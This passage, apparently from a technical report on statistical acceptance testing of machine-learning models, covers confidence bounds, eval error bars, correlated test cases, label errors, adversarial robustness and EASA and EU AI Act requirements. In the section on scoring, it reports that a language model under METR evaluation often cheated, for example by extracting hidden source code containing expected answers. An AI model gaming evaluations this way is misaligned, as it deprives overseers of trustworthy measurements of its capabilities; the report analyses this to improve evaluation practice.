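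Even at a 95% confidence level, fewer than 95% of accepted models may meet the limit. The share depends on the quality of the models that developers submit, which the test result cannot show. Suppose developers submit 100 models to the 299-trial test, 80 with a failure rate of 1% and 20 with a rate of 0.1%. On average, about 4 of the 80 and 15 of the 20 pass, so roughly a fifth of the accepted models do not have a rate below 1%.

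### Testing a training process

The same bound applies when the acceptance decision covers models that developers will train later. Each trial is a complete retraining followed by an acceptance test, and a failure is a model that doesn't pass. If 29 out of 29 retrained models pass, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the process yields passing models at least 90% of the time. If one model fails, the same claim requires 45 passes out of 46. If the criterion requires 95% of retrained models to pass, the developer needs 59 passes out of 59 for the same confidence.

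Testing fewer retrained models supports a much weaker claim. If ten out of ten pass, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 74% of retrained models would pass. If 50 out of 50 pass, that lower bound rises to 94%. The retrained models have to differ in their training data as well as their random seeds, because future models will differ in both.

### Error bars for small tests

Many evaluations replace the exact interval with a simpler one, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Position* that this normal approximation fails on small tests. When a test has no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width and wrongly implies certainty. For 20 trials without a failure, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9%.

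They also simulated thousands of evaluations with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. They recommend either the Wilson interval, a better approximation for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely, and they regard the exact interval as needlessly wide.

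That advice suits a researcher who wants intervals that are right on average over many evaluations. An acceptance test has to control the risk at one value, the limit. The one-sided Wilson formula requires 268 failure-free trials to show a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence, but a model with a rate of exactly 1% would pass such a test 6.8% of the time. The exact bound requires 299 trials, which keeps this risk below 5%. The Bayesian interval requires 298, almost the same as the exact bound.

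### Models that answer differently each time

A language model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) therefore divides the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the answers. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

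A model's temperature setting controls how varied its answers are. Miller advises against lowering it to remove the randomness, because this can introduce bias. Suppose a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right ranges evenly from a third to 1 across the questions. Its average accuracy is 67%. At a temperature of zero it always gives its more likely answer, so it scores 75% on the test. An acceptance test should use the temperature at which the system will run.

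NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, on the exact questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, on the wider population of similar questions. Confidence intervals for generalised accuracy are wider because they also account for the choice of test questions, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Approval for use normally depends on generalised accuracy, because users will ask questions that aren't in the test. The report also demonstrates a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question. This model often gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions about the data.

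Sometimes the criterion is relative, for instance that an update must be no worse than the model it replaces. Testers then gain precision by giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, because the models tend to find the same questions hard. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives typical figures for HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems:

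| Comparison | Smallest difference that is statistically significant |
|---|---|
| Separate averages | 11 points |
| Separate averages, several answers per question | 8 points |
| Paired by question | 8 points |
| Paired by question, several answers per question | 2 to 4 points |

Wang measured over 100,000 pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, randomness in the answers usually contributes more variance than the choice of questions, so asking each question several times is often worthwhile. But a tester who reports only the scatter between repeated runs on the same questions leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

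Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a paired test needs. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level requires about 7.85 × V/δ² questions, where V is the variance of the difference on a single question. With V = 1/9 and a true difference of 3 percentage points, the test needs 969 questions. A 200-question test that finds no significant difference is therefore poor evidence that an update did no harm.

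### Cases that are not independent

These formulas assume independent cases. Correlation between cases doesn't bias the average result, but it makes the stated uncertainty too small. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several questions wrong. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points for one model when treating the questions as independent, and 1.34 points when allowing for the shared passages. Since the standard error falls with the square root of the number of cases, the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones.

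Tests of physical systems can lose far more of their effective sample size to correlation between trials. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second records 29,956 of them in less than 17 minutes, but consecutive pictures show almost the same scene, so they provide far too few independent trials to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Suppose engineers run 100 driving scenarios 300 times each without a failure. If each scenario always has the same outcome, the 30,000 runs count as 100 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.01%.

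Testers can detect correlated failures by grouping cases that share a source, such as a passage, a patient, a journey or a camera, and checking whether failures cluster within groups. The correction Miller uses needs many groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that with little data the corrected intervals are still too narrow, and they recommend a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly. Testers learn more by adding patients or journeys than by adding images of the same ones.

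### Three ways a test set misleads

The test set may be unrepresentative. Testers can compare its mix of weather, equipment or users with records from operation, but this reveals only differences that somebody thought to record. For simulated data, they can rebuild recorded real scenes in the simulator and compare the model's results scene by scene. Suppose the model fails on 1.2% of scenes only in reality, on 0.4% only in simulation, and on 0.8% in both. The failure rate is then 2% on real scenes and 1.2% on simulated ones, as in the earlier example. By Miller's formula, testers need about 1,950 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, which is almost four times as many real cases as in the 500-case test that the simulation was supposed to improve on.

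Reusing a test set to choose between models inflates the winner's score. Suppose a developer has 20 models, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and chooses the one that scores highest on 1,000 test images. If the models' errors are independent, the winner's expected score is 91.8%, and the extra 1.8 percentage points are due to luck. The gain is smaller in practice because models tend to fail on the same images. Even if every test uses fresh data, a developer who can keep trying may eventually pass by chance. If a developer submits ten poor versions of a model, each with a failure rate of 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one completes a new 299-trial test without a failure and passes.

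Testers can detect the effects of reuse by testing the chosen model once on data that nobody used to develop or select it. A clear drop in the score suggests that the earlier result was inflated. Keeping such data secret matters for models trained on large parts of the internet, because their training data may include public test questions. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that evaluates models on data their developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

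Wrong labels can make the measured failure rate too high or too low. Suppose a model makes a yes-or-no decision and is wrong 0.1% of the time, but 1% of the test labels are wrong, independently of the model's errors. The test counts a failure whenever exactly one of the two is wrong, so the measured failure rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true one. A criterion with a 1% limit would probably reject this model. The bias reverses if the model repeats the mistakes in the labels. For example, if the people who labelled the test images overlooked distant pedestrians, and the model learned from similar labels, the test counts the model's misses as correct answers.

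To measure label errors, experts can relabel a random sample of the test cases without seeing the original labels or the model's answers. They should not check only the apparent failures. This is quicker, but it can only make the model look better, because it removes false failures without finding the real ones that wrong labels hide.

### Attacks and proofs

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, while proofs give only a lower bound because some images may be robust even though the method cannot prove it.

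Suppose a tester has 10,000 images. The model misclassifies 4,000 of them, either unaltered or under attack, and a proof shows that it is robust on 3,500 others. Its robust accuracy on these images is therefore between 35% and 60%. If the criterion is at least 30%, the tester can accept the model based on the proof. If it is 65%, the tester can reject the model based on the errors found. At 50%, the test is inconclusive. More images would reduce the random error, which is only about half a percentage point, but closing the 25-point gap requires a stronger attack or a sharper proof.

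Several checks can expose a weak attack. If extra steps or new random starting points keep lowering the robust accuracy, the original attack stopped too soon. If an attack that can change pixels without limit still leaves the model with high accuracy, the attack is broken. An attack that uses the network's gradients should do at least as well as one that uses only its outputs. The most demanding check is an adaptive attack. One lowered the robust accuracy of the MeanSparse CIFAR-10 network by 2.2 points, about five times the standard error of the original result.

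Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, argue that it is often better to estimate the share of inputs near a given image that the model gets wrong than to measure the worst case, because every practical application accepts some risk. This makes sense for sensor noise. If one permitted change in a billion causes an error, noise will hardly ever produce that change, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly. The criterion therefore has to limit either the share of errors or the worst case, depending on the threat model.

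### Sampling rare conditions more often

A test set that mirrors normal operation contains few dangerous cases. Testers can include more of them and then correct for the difference, a method called importance sampling. Each case's weight is its probability in operation divided by its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failed cases' weights divided by the number of test cases.

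Suppose fog at night makes up 0.1% of driving, and a detector fails on 10% of such cases but never otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. An ordinary sample of 10,000 cases would contain about ten from foggy nights and one failure, and the standard error would be as large as the rate itself. If the testers instead draw half of the 10,000 cases from foggy nights, they see about 500 failures. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002/10,000, again 1 in 10,000, but the standard error is only about 4% of the rate. An ordinary sample would need over five million cases to be as precise.

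The improvement depends on the detector never failing in other conditions, and the test provides little evidence of that. Its 5,000 cases from those conditions produced no failures, which only shows that the failure rate there is below 0.06%, six times the overall figure. Each of these cases has a weight of 1.998, so a single failure among them would triple the estimate. Importance sampling therefore works well when engineers already have good evidence of where the failures are. The weights can also be wrong: if fog at night makes up 0.2% of driving, the true failure rate is twice the estimate, however many cases the testers use.

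Multilevel splitting, which Dong and colleagues use for images, estimates the probability of a rare failure by breaking it into a chain of more common events. To estimate a probability of one in a million, the program first keeps the 10% of random inputs that come closest to causing an error. It then generates new inputs at least as close as those and again keeps the closest 10%. After six such stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶. With 1,000 inputs per stage, this takes 6,000 inputs instead of millions.

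### Weighting robustness by operating conditions

Dong and colleagues combine local robustness tests with the operating conditions in a single failure rate. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and calculate

failure rate = the sum over cells of (probability that the next input falls in the cell) × (failure rate within the cell).

One method divides the input space into cells smaller than the shortest distance between known examples of different classes, so that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. It estimates the probability of each cell from operational data, and the failure rate within it by testing random inputs. It then multiplies each cell's probability by its failure rate, adds up the products to estimate the overall failure rate, and includes the uncertainty of both estimates in the result.

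They demonstrated this on an artificial problem whose inputs are points in a square, divided into 250 × 250 cells. The failure rate was 0.30% when all cells were weighted equally and 0.49% when they were weighted by the operating conditions. The second rate was higher because the model tended to fail near the middle of the square, where inputs were also most common.

An ordinary test on the same problem gave an error of 1.80%. Dong and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the robustness of the model, but their method of labelling cells may also contribute. Where a cell contains no data, they treat the model's most frequent answer as correct. If the model is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no failures there.

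The published confidence bound also needs checking. Dong and colleagues estimate a failure rate of 0.4891% and give a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%. Their formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, but the published bound matches the estimate plus 1.96 times the number they list as the variance. If that number really is the variance, the bound should be about 0.9%.

Photographs have too many possible cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues compress the images with a second network, estimate from the compressed versions how common each kind of image is, and test only a sample of small regions around images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the ordinary test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the weighted failure rate, so the less accurate model was more reliable by their measure.

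That conclusion depends on what the inputs in a region look like. Dong and colleagues assume that all combinations of pixel changes up to a tenth of the full brightness range are equally likely. If a real camera produces much less noise than that, the standard model could well be the more reliable choice. They also acknowledge as a weakness that the method needs data collected under the operating conditions, while developers often collect equal numbers of examples from each class.

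### When scoring matters more than sample size

A recent evaluation of a language model shows how far a scoring decision can move a result. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half of the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

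| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The interval for the standard method is wide, with an upper end eight times the lower. But changing the scoring multiplies the estimate by at least 24, which puts it far outside that interval. The interval reflects how much the result might vary with other tasks and attempts under the same scoring rule, not the effect of changing the rule. Discarding the attempts is not a neutral compromise, because it left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

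Which scoring rule is cautious depends on what the criterion is for. Counting cheating as failure lowers the estimate of a model's capabilities, so it is strict when a model has to be capable enough for a job and lenient when the criterion sets a ceiling on dangerous capabilities. With a ceiling of 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under METR's standard method, even if the whole interval had to be below the ceiling, and fail under either of the other two methods. The criterion therefore has to include the scoring rule before anyone sees the results.

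METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, supplied.

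## What standards and regulators require

Developers of aircraft, cars and medical devices also have to choose their measures and thresholds before testing, and a regulator often reviews the choice. The main frameworks for these products set no general figure for accuracy or robustness, so developers choose and justify their own. The frameworks differ mainly in how much detail they prescribe for the measurements and who checks the result.

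### EASA's objectives for aviation

Aviation has unusually detailed requirements for bias, variance and robustness. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set them out in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It is guidance for companies seeking approval until formal rules exist. Most of its objectives come with an "anticipated means of compliance", a method EASA expects to accept.

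The introduction to Issue 02 lists the trade-off between model bias and model variance among the main challenges. It lists robustness separately and doesn't describe it as conflicting with accuracy. *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, a special condition from the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, repeats the point about bias and variance.

EASA's objective LM-02 requires applicants to define acceptable levels of bias, variance, robustness and stability, and the performance they expect on training, validation and test data. EASA gives no figures because the levels generally depend on the use. For stability, the size of the perturbation should be representative of operating conditions. For example, if a camera's noise changes pixel values by up to 3, the applicant should test changes of that size rather than the limit of 8 from image benchmarks. Applicants must also confirm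 that the system does not keep learning in operation, because EASA does not yet accept systems that do.

Applicants have to set all these levels together under LM-02, so they face the accuracy-robustness trade-off even though the objective doesn't mention it. Suppose an applicant required 95% clean accuracy and 80% robust accuracy under a limit of 8/255, for a task as hard as CIFAR-10. The leading model on RobustBench falls short of both levels, so the applicant would almost certainly have to revise at least one.

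The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a research project for EASA, gives examples of performance targets for particular uses. For software that transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions, the target was a word error rate of 10%, regardless of noise, accent or speed of speech. Software that looks for damage on aircraft was meant to detect all or most of it, with a target of 95% accuracy. If accuracy here means the share of all cases classified correctly, a program that never reports damage could meet the target when no more than 5% of cases involve damage.

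The objectives that follow LM-02 tell applicants what to measure:

| Objective | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|
| LM-04 | Give quantifiable bounds on how much worse the model may do on new data |
| LM-07-SL | Account for the bias-variance trade-off in choosing a model family, and show that training is reproducible |
| LM-08 | Ensure that the selected model's bias and variance meet the levels set under LM-02 |
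| LM-09 | Measure the trained model's performance on the test data |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm |
| LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained model throughout its operating conditions |
| LM-13 | Verify the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions |
| LM-14 | Check the bounds from LM-04 on the test data |

### A bound that allows a gap of 55 points

LM-04 concerns the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in operation. EASA gives a bound from statistical learning theory as an example. With probability at least 1 − δ,

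gap < √( [d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)] / N ),

where N is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of inputs, suitably placed, to which the family can assign two labels in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because a line can separate three points however they are labelled, as long as they don't lie in a row, but no four points allow this.

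Suppose d is 1 million, which is modest for a modern network, and N is 10 million. Then ln(2N/d) is ln 20, or about 3.0, and the expression under the root is about 0.30. The bound is 0.547, or about 55 percentage points. A model with a 1% error rate in training could therefore be wrong 55% of the time in operation without violating the bound. The required confidence makes almost no difference, because lowering δ from 5% to one in a million adds about 11 to a numerator of 3 million.

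More data would tighten the bound only slowly. With the same VC dimension, the applicant would need about 3.5 billion training examples to bring the gap down to 5 points. EASA acknowledges that for large models such as neural networks, the bounds are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data, and it hopes researchers will find tighter ones. The MLEAP Consortium reviewed the available methods and lists misunderstanding of these bounds among the significant pitfalls in practice.

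EASA also accepts bounds that do not depend on the model's complexity, which applicants can obtain from a separate test set. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the rate measured on n independent cases by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) or more is at most δ. With 600 test cases and a δ of 5%, that margin is 5 percentage points. It holds for a model of any size, provided that nobody used the cases to train or choose the model. A bound based on the model's complexity would need billions of training examples to give the same margin. When errors are rare, the exact binomial bound is tighter than Hoeffding's. EASA considers the need for a large test set a drawback, but showing that a model meets a strict limit on its failure rate requires one anyway.

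The choice of method also affects what LM-14 can show. If the applicant relies on the VC bound, almost no test result can contradict it. With a training error of 1%, even a test error of 40% would lie within the gap it allows. If the bound comes from the test set, checking it on the same set is circular, so the applicant needs a second, independent set. Both methods also assume that the data come from the same distribution as the inputs in operation, so neither accounts for bias from an unrepresentative test set.

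### How an overfitted model can pass LM-08

For LM-08, EASA proposes to measure bias as the mean of the in-sample error (the error on the training data) and variance as the statistical variance of that error. EASA wants applicants to look for systematic training errors, which can indicate that a model is too simple for its task. But the two measures give very little indication of whether a model has memorised its training data.

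If each of the rival distance estimator's five models reproduced every distance in its own training set exactly, the mean and variance of the training errors would both be zero, and all five models would meet any level the applicant could have set. Their estimates for the obstacle 50 metres away would still have a variance of 17.2.

Real networks behave similarly. Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting, in which error under attack kept falling on the training images while it rose on new images. An applicant who used the training error for LM-08 would have recorded an improvement.

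For a classifier, the variance adds nothing to the error rate, because each answer counts as 0 or 1 and a training error rate of e always has a variance of e(1 − e). A rate of 5% gives a variance of 0.0475, whether retrained models would agree on every image or on hardly any. The proposal could also be read as the mean and variance of training error over several training runs, but that would not help either, because five models that have each memorised their data all have a training error of zero.

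The means of compliance for LM-07-SL is much better ("SL" stands for supervised learning, in which developers train on labelled examples). There, EASA wants applicants to evaluate the bias and variance of the model family on validation data, which the models have not trained on. It suggests several ways to estimate them:

- In k-fold sampling, developers divide the data into k parts and train k models, leaving out a different part each time.
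- In bootstrapping, they draw examples at random from the training set, with replacement, until they have a new set of the same size. They train a model on it and repeat the process.
- In the jack-knife, they leave out one example at a time and train on the rest.

To estimate variance, the developers compare the models' predictions on the same held-out inputs. In the distance example, this would reveal the variance of 17.2, which is not visible in the training errors. In ten-fold cross-validation, however, any two training sets share eight ninths of their examples, so the models differ less than they would if each had fresh data. A bootstrap set repeats some examples and contains only about 63% of the originals, so models trained on it tend to be slightly worse. The jack-knife would require a million training runs for a million examples. EASA's list also includes testing one trained model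 on a single held-out set, which measures error on new data but not how much retrained models would differ.

An overfitted model that passed LM-08 would probably still fail LM-09, which requires a measurement on test data. But LM-09 covers only that trained model, not later models of the same design. Applicants could close this gap by also reporting the resampling estimates from LM-07-SL under LM-08.

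EASA also advises applicants to choose a model family complex enough to keep bias low but not so complex that variance is high. It allows a simpler family with more bias if the performance requirements are met, because simpler models are usually easier to train and explain. However, the experiments on wide networks showed that a simpler family does not always have lower variance.

### Stability and robustness as separate objectives

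LM-11 is the EASA objective closest to model variance. Under it, the applicant analyses how much the trained model changes with replaced data points, noise, labelling errors, random initialisation and training settings. The result of this analysis depends on the test images. In the study by D'Amour and colleagues, copies of ResNet-50 looked stable on unaltered images but not on pixelated ones. EASA does not specify which images to use for LM-11, so a careful applicant would include images that cover the adverse conditions in LM-13.

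LM-12 concerns the stability of one finished model in operation, when its inputs fluctuate in expected ways, such as from sensor noise. The applicant has to test nominal, edge and corner cases throughout the operating conditions. A stable model can still be wrong, so a good result here is useful only together with the accuracy measured under LM-09.

Under LM-13, applicants should test robustness on three kinds of case: difficult cases within the operating conditions, such as snow or fog for a camera; cases from outside the training distribution; and "adversarial" cases. EASA uses "adversarial" more broadly than researchers do, for cases that do not follow from the requirements but may still affect the expected behaviour. It sets no attack limit, so two applicants could both claim to meet LM-13 after testing against very different attacks. A reviewer has to read the threat model before comparing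 their figures.

EASA considers formal methods promising but notes that they can currently evaluate a model only in the neighbourhood of particular inputs. Optimisation programs can also search for inputs that make the model fail, and the agency suggests adding these to the training data and retraining. This is a form of adversarial training, so it may lower clean accuracy. An applicant who retrains the model this way has to repeat the LM-09 measurement. If the developers used failures from the test set to guide the retraining, they may also need a new test set, because the old one is no longer independent.

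### From guidance to aviation rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to EASA, it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act, which includes the Act's requirement for accuracy and robustness. The proposal would turn existing guidance into regulation. It creates a general framework for all sectors of aviation, and EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal will connect this framework to existing aviation rules. The assurance required will depend on how much authority the AI has and how it affects safety.

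EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, as well as symbolic AI and advanced automation with little or no human involvement. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described Issue 03 as proposed. The paper lists questions that regulators could put to applicants, including how they verified that a model performs at "an appropriate level" and generalises robustly, but it does not suggest a figure.

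EASA expects help with the methods from ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard that EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States are writing together. The standard was still in preparation when Issue 02 came out. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, also describes industry standards as under development. When they wrote it, they expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

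EASA limits the uses of machine learning it will accept until the methods mature. Aviation engineers assign components a development assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially exclude machine-learning components at levels A and B. This limit reduces risk more than any single accuracy threshold, because it keeps the models out of the functions where an error would do the most harm.

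The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual applications instead of general objectives. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company chose a level D function, and the pilot could always ignore the advice. It submitted a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on what evidence would show compliance and recorded the agreement in an issue paper. Because the figures are negotiated for one product, they can fit it closely, but they give the next applicant less guidance.

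### The AI Act's "appropriate level"

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. A system is high-risk if its use is on a list of sensitive ones, such as education or law enforcement, or if it is part of a regulated product that needs a third-party assessment. A melanoma detector would probably fall into the second group because it is a medical device.

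The law does not define "appropriate". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the European Commission uses "accuracy" to mean a system's ability to perform its intended task, not the share of correct predictions. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, selects the measures and thresholds. Its technical documentation must list the measures, justify them, and give the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. In most cases the provider also assesses its own compliance, although some products need an independent assessment.

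Article 15 of the EU AI Act treats natural and deliberate perturbations separately. Its robustness requirement covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, while its cybersecurity requirement covers adversarial examples. A good score on foggy images is therefore not enough to meet the whole article. The article also does not rank accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If adversarial training raises accuracy on adversarial examples by 10 points and lowers accuracy on clean inputs by 5, the provider has to decide whether both levels are still appropriate.

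*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (2026), reports that an amendment of July 2026 postponed the EU's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date applies to the melanoma detector.

European standards bodies are preparing a standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, to support Article 15. It was still being drafted in January 2026, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who expect it to cover how providers select, measure and validate their metrics and what they must document. Once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, systems that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, though using it remains voluntary.

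According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the standard is unlikely to contain general thresholds because EU standards bodies usually avoid difficult value judgments and experts do not agree on acceptable error rates across such different uses. Article 15 also tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but the researchers found it unclear whether anyone was developing them.

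### Four choices in testing a melanoma detector

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues begin with a skin cancer app whose maker claims 99.8% accuracy. If two in every thousand people tested have melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is also 99.8% accurate. The researchers identify four choices that determine whether a model counts as accurate enough: which measures to use, how to balance them, how to take the measurements and where to set the thresholds.

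Suppose a provider tests two models on 10,000 moles, 100 of which are melanomas:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, out of 100 | 95 | 70 |
| Healthy moles flagged, out of 9,900 | 990 | 99 |
| Accuracy | 90.1% | 98.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Precision | 8.8% | 41.4% |
| F1 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas found and the share of healthy moles cleared. Precision is the share of flagged moles that are melanomas. Model B scores higher on accuracy, precision and F1, but model A scores higher on balanced accuracy. The first choice, which measure to use, can therefore reverse the ranking on its own.

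The second choice is how to balance misses against false alarms. Model A finds 25 more melanomas and flags 891 more healthy moles, so it is better if one miss is at least as bad as 36 false alarms. A provider can write such a weighting into the measure, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that this assumes one can weigh a patient's death against a health service's efficiency, which some ethicists dispute.

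Many developers instead use an F-score, with a setting β that gives more weight to finding melanomas. The effect of β is hard to interpret. In this example, model A scores higher than model B only once β reaches about 4.9, and it is not obvious that this value corresponds to 36 false alarms per miss. Reporting misses and false alarms separately makes the performance easier to see, though the provider still has to weigh them when setting a threshold for each.

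The third choice concerns the test data and the uncertainty. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen groups the same in the training and test sets. This is difficult with several properties at once. Two sexes, four age groups and six skin types make 48 combinations, so a test set with 100 melanomas has an average of about two per combination. If a provider preserves the proportions for each property but not for the combinations, the test set may contain hardly any melanomas from older women with dark skin, and poor performance on this group would go unnoticed.

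Several pictures may also come from one patient. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that it may be better to put all of a patient's pictures in the same set, so that the test measures how well the model does on new patients. This makes it harder to balance the properties of individual pictures. Testers commonly estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, which here means drawing new test sets from the original one and measuring how much the score changes. They should draw all of a patient's pictures together, since pictures of the same patient are not independent.

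The fourth choice is the threshold. If the detector replaces a dermatologist's check-up for high-risk patients, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think it has to do better than dermatologists. If it only supports general practitioners, a lower level may be enough. Someone also has to decide whether to compare it with the average dermatologist or the best one. Suppose dermatologists find 90% of melanomas. Model A found 95%, but with only 100 melanomas the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%. As in the diabetic-eye trial, whether the model passes depends on whether the whole interval has to be above the threshold.

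Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want providers to document all four choices and the judgements behind them. An assessor could then see that a provider chose model B because of its F1 score, but not whether missing 30 melanomas in 100 is acceptable. The Act leaves that judgement first to the provider and then to the authorities and courts.

### Safety cases, driving and retrained medical devices

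Like the AI Act, other frameworks let developers set their own acceptance thresholds, but they tie those thresholds more closely to an argument, a risk or a plan. AMLAS, guidance that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, is built around a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers translate the safety requirements of the whole system into performance and robustness requirements for the model. They then have to justify the translation, the data, the training and the verification.

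In a safety case, the developer proposes a threshold, such as 95%, and must show that it is enough to keep the whole system safe. A list of measures alone doesn't show this. The reviewer then accepts or rejects the threshold. AMLAS also separates the data that developers use for internal testing from the data for final verification, much as EASA requires an independent test set.

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) addresses hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera system mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes. In the standard, an acceptance criterion describes when the remaining risk is reasonable, so it corresponds to the risk acceptance criteria for a whole system. A validation target is a value the manufacturer uses to argue that the criterion is met, such as a number of test hours without a certain event.

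Suppose the manufacturer's acceptance criterion is fewer than one dangerous false braking event per 100,000 hours of driving. If such events occur independently and at a constant rate, about 300,000 hours without one would show with 95% confidence that the vehicle meets the criterion. The manufacturer sets both the criterion and this validation target, and has to defend the link between them. If the test hours include too little driving in low sun and long shadows, the vehicle can meet the target and still violate the criterion.

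The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers seek advance authorisation for updates to medical software they intend to retrain. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the intended changes, their expected benefits and risks, and the method for making and testing them, including the acceptance criteria for each new version. The FDA therefore reviews the criteria before the new versions exist. If it authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that stay within it without a new application for each one.

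Such a plan is a practical way to handle model variance because every retrained version has to pass its own test. But a manufacturer that keeps retraining gets repeated chances to pass by luck. A plan can reduce this risk by requiring a stricter test after each failure, or requiring the manufacturer to find the cause before trying again.

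## Setting thresholds and choosing between an accurate and a robust model

When a standard doesn't set numerical thresholds, the developer has to define "safe enough" as a number. Engineers usually start from the harm they can tolerate, work out how often the model may fail, and subtract a margin for the uncertainty of the test. This gives a limit for one kind of error. To choose between an accurate model and a robust one, they also need a rule for weighing errors on ordinary inputs against errors under attack.

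### From a tolerable rate of harm to a limit for the model

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* works through the first part for a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. It reaches its tolerable miss probability of about 0.124 per image in five steps:

1. Engineers rate the severity of a failure. The pilot is still looking out for signs, so a missing alert counts as minor, and aviation guidance tolerates minor failures at a rate of 1 in 1,000 flight hours.
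2. They divide this allowance among the parts of the system that could cause the failure. Missed detections get 4 in 10,000 flights. An average flight passes two signs, which leaves 2 in 10,000 for each.
3. They count the detector's chances to see a sign. The aircraft's top taxiing speed, its braking, the pilot's reaction time and a detection range of 85 metres leave time for 12 images.
4. They choose a confirmation rule. The system reports a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it fails only after 7 or more misses.
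5. They solve for the miss probability per image, p, at which 7 or more misses are as rare as step 2 requires:

the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of [12!/(i!(12 − i)!)] · pⁱ(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.0002.

The largest p that satisfies this is about 0.124, so with 12 images the detector needs to find 87.6% of signs. With only one image, it would need to find 99.98%.
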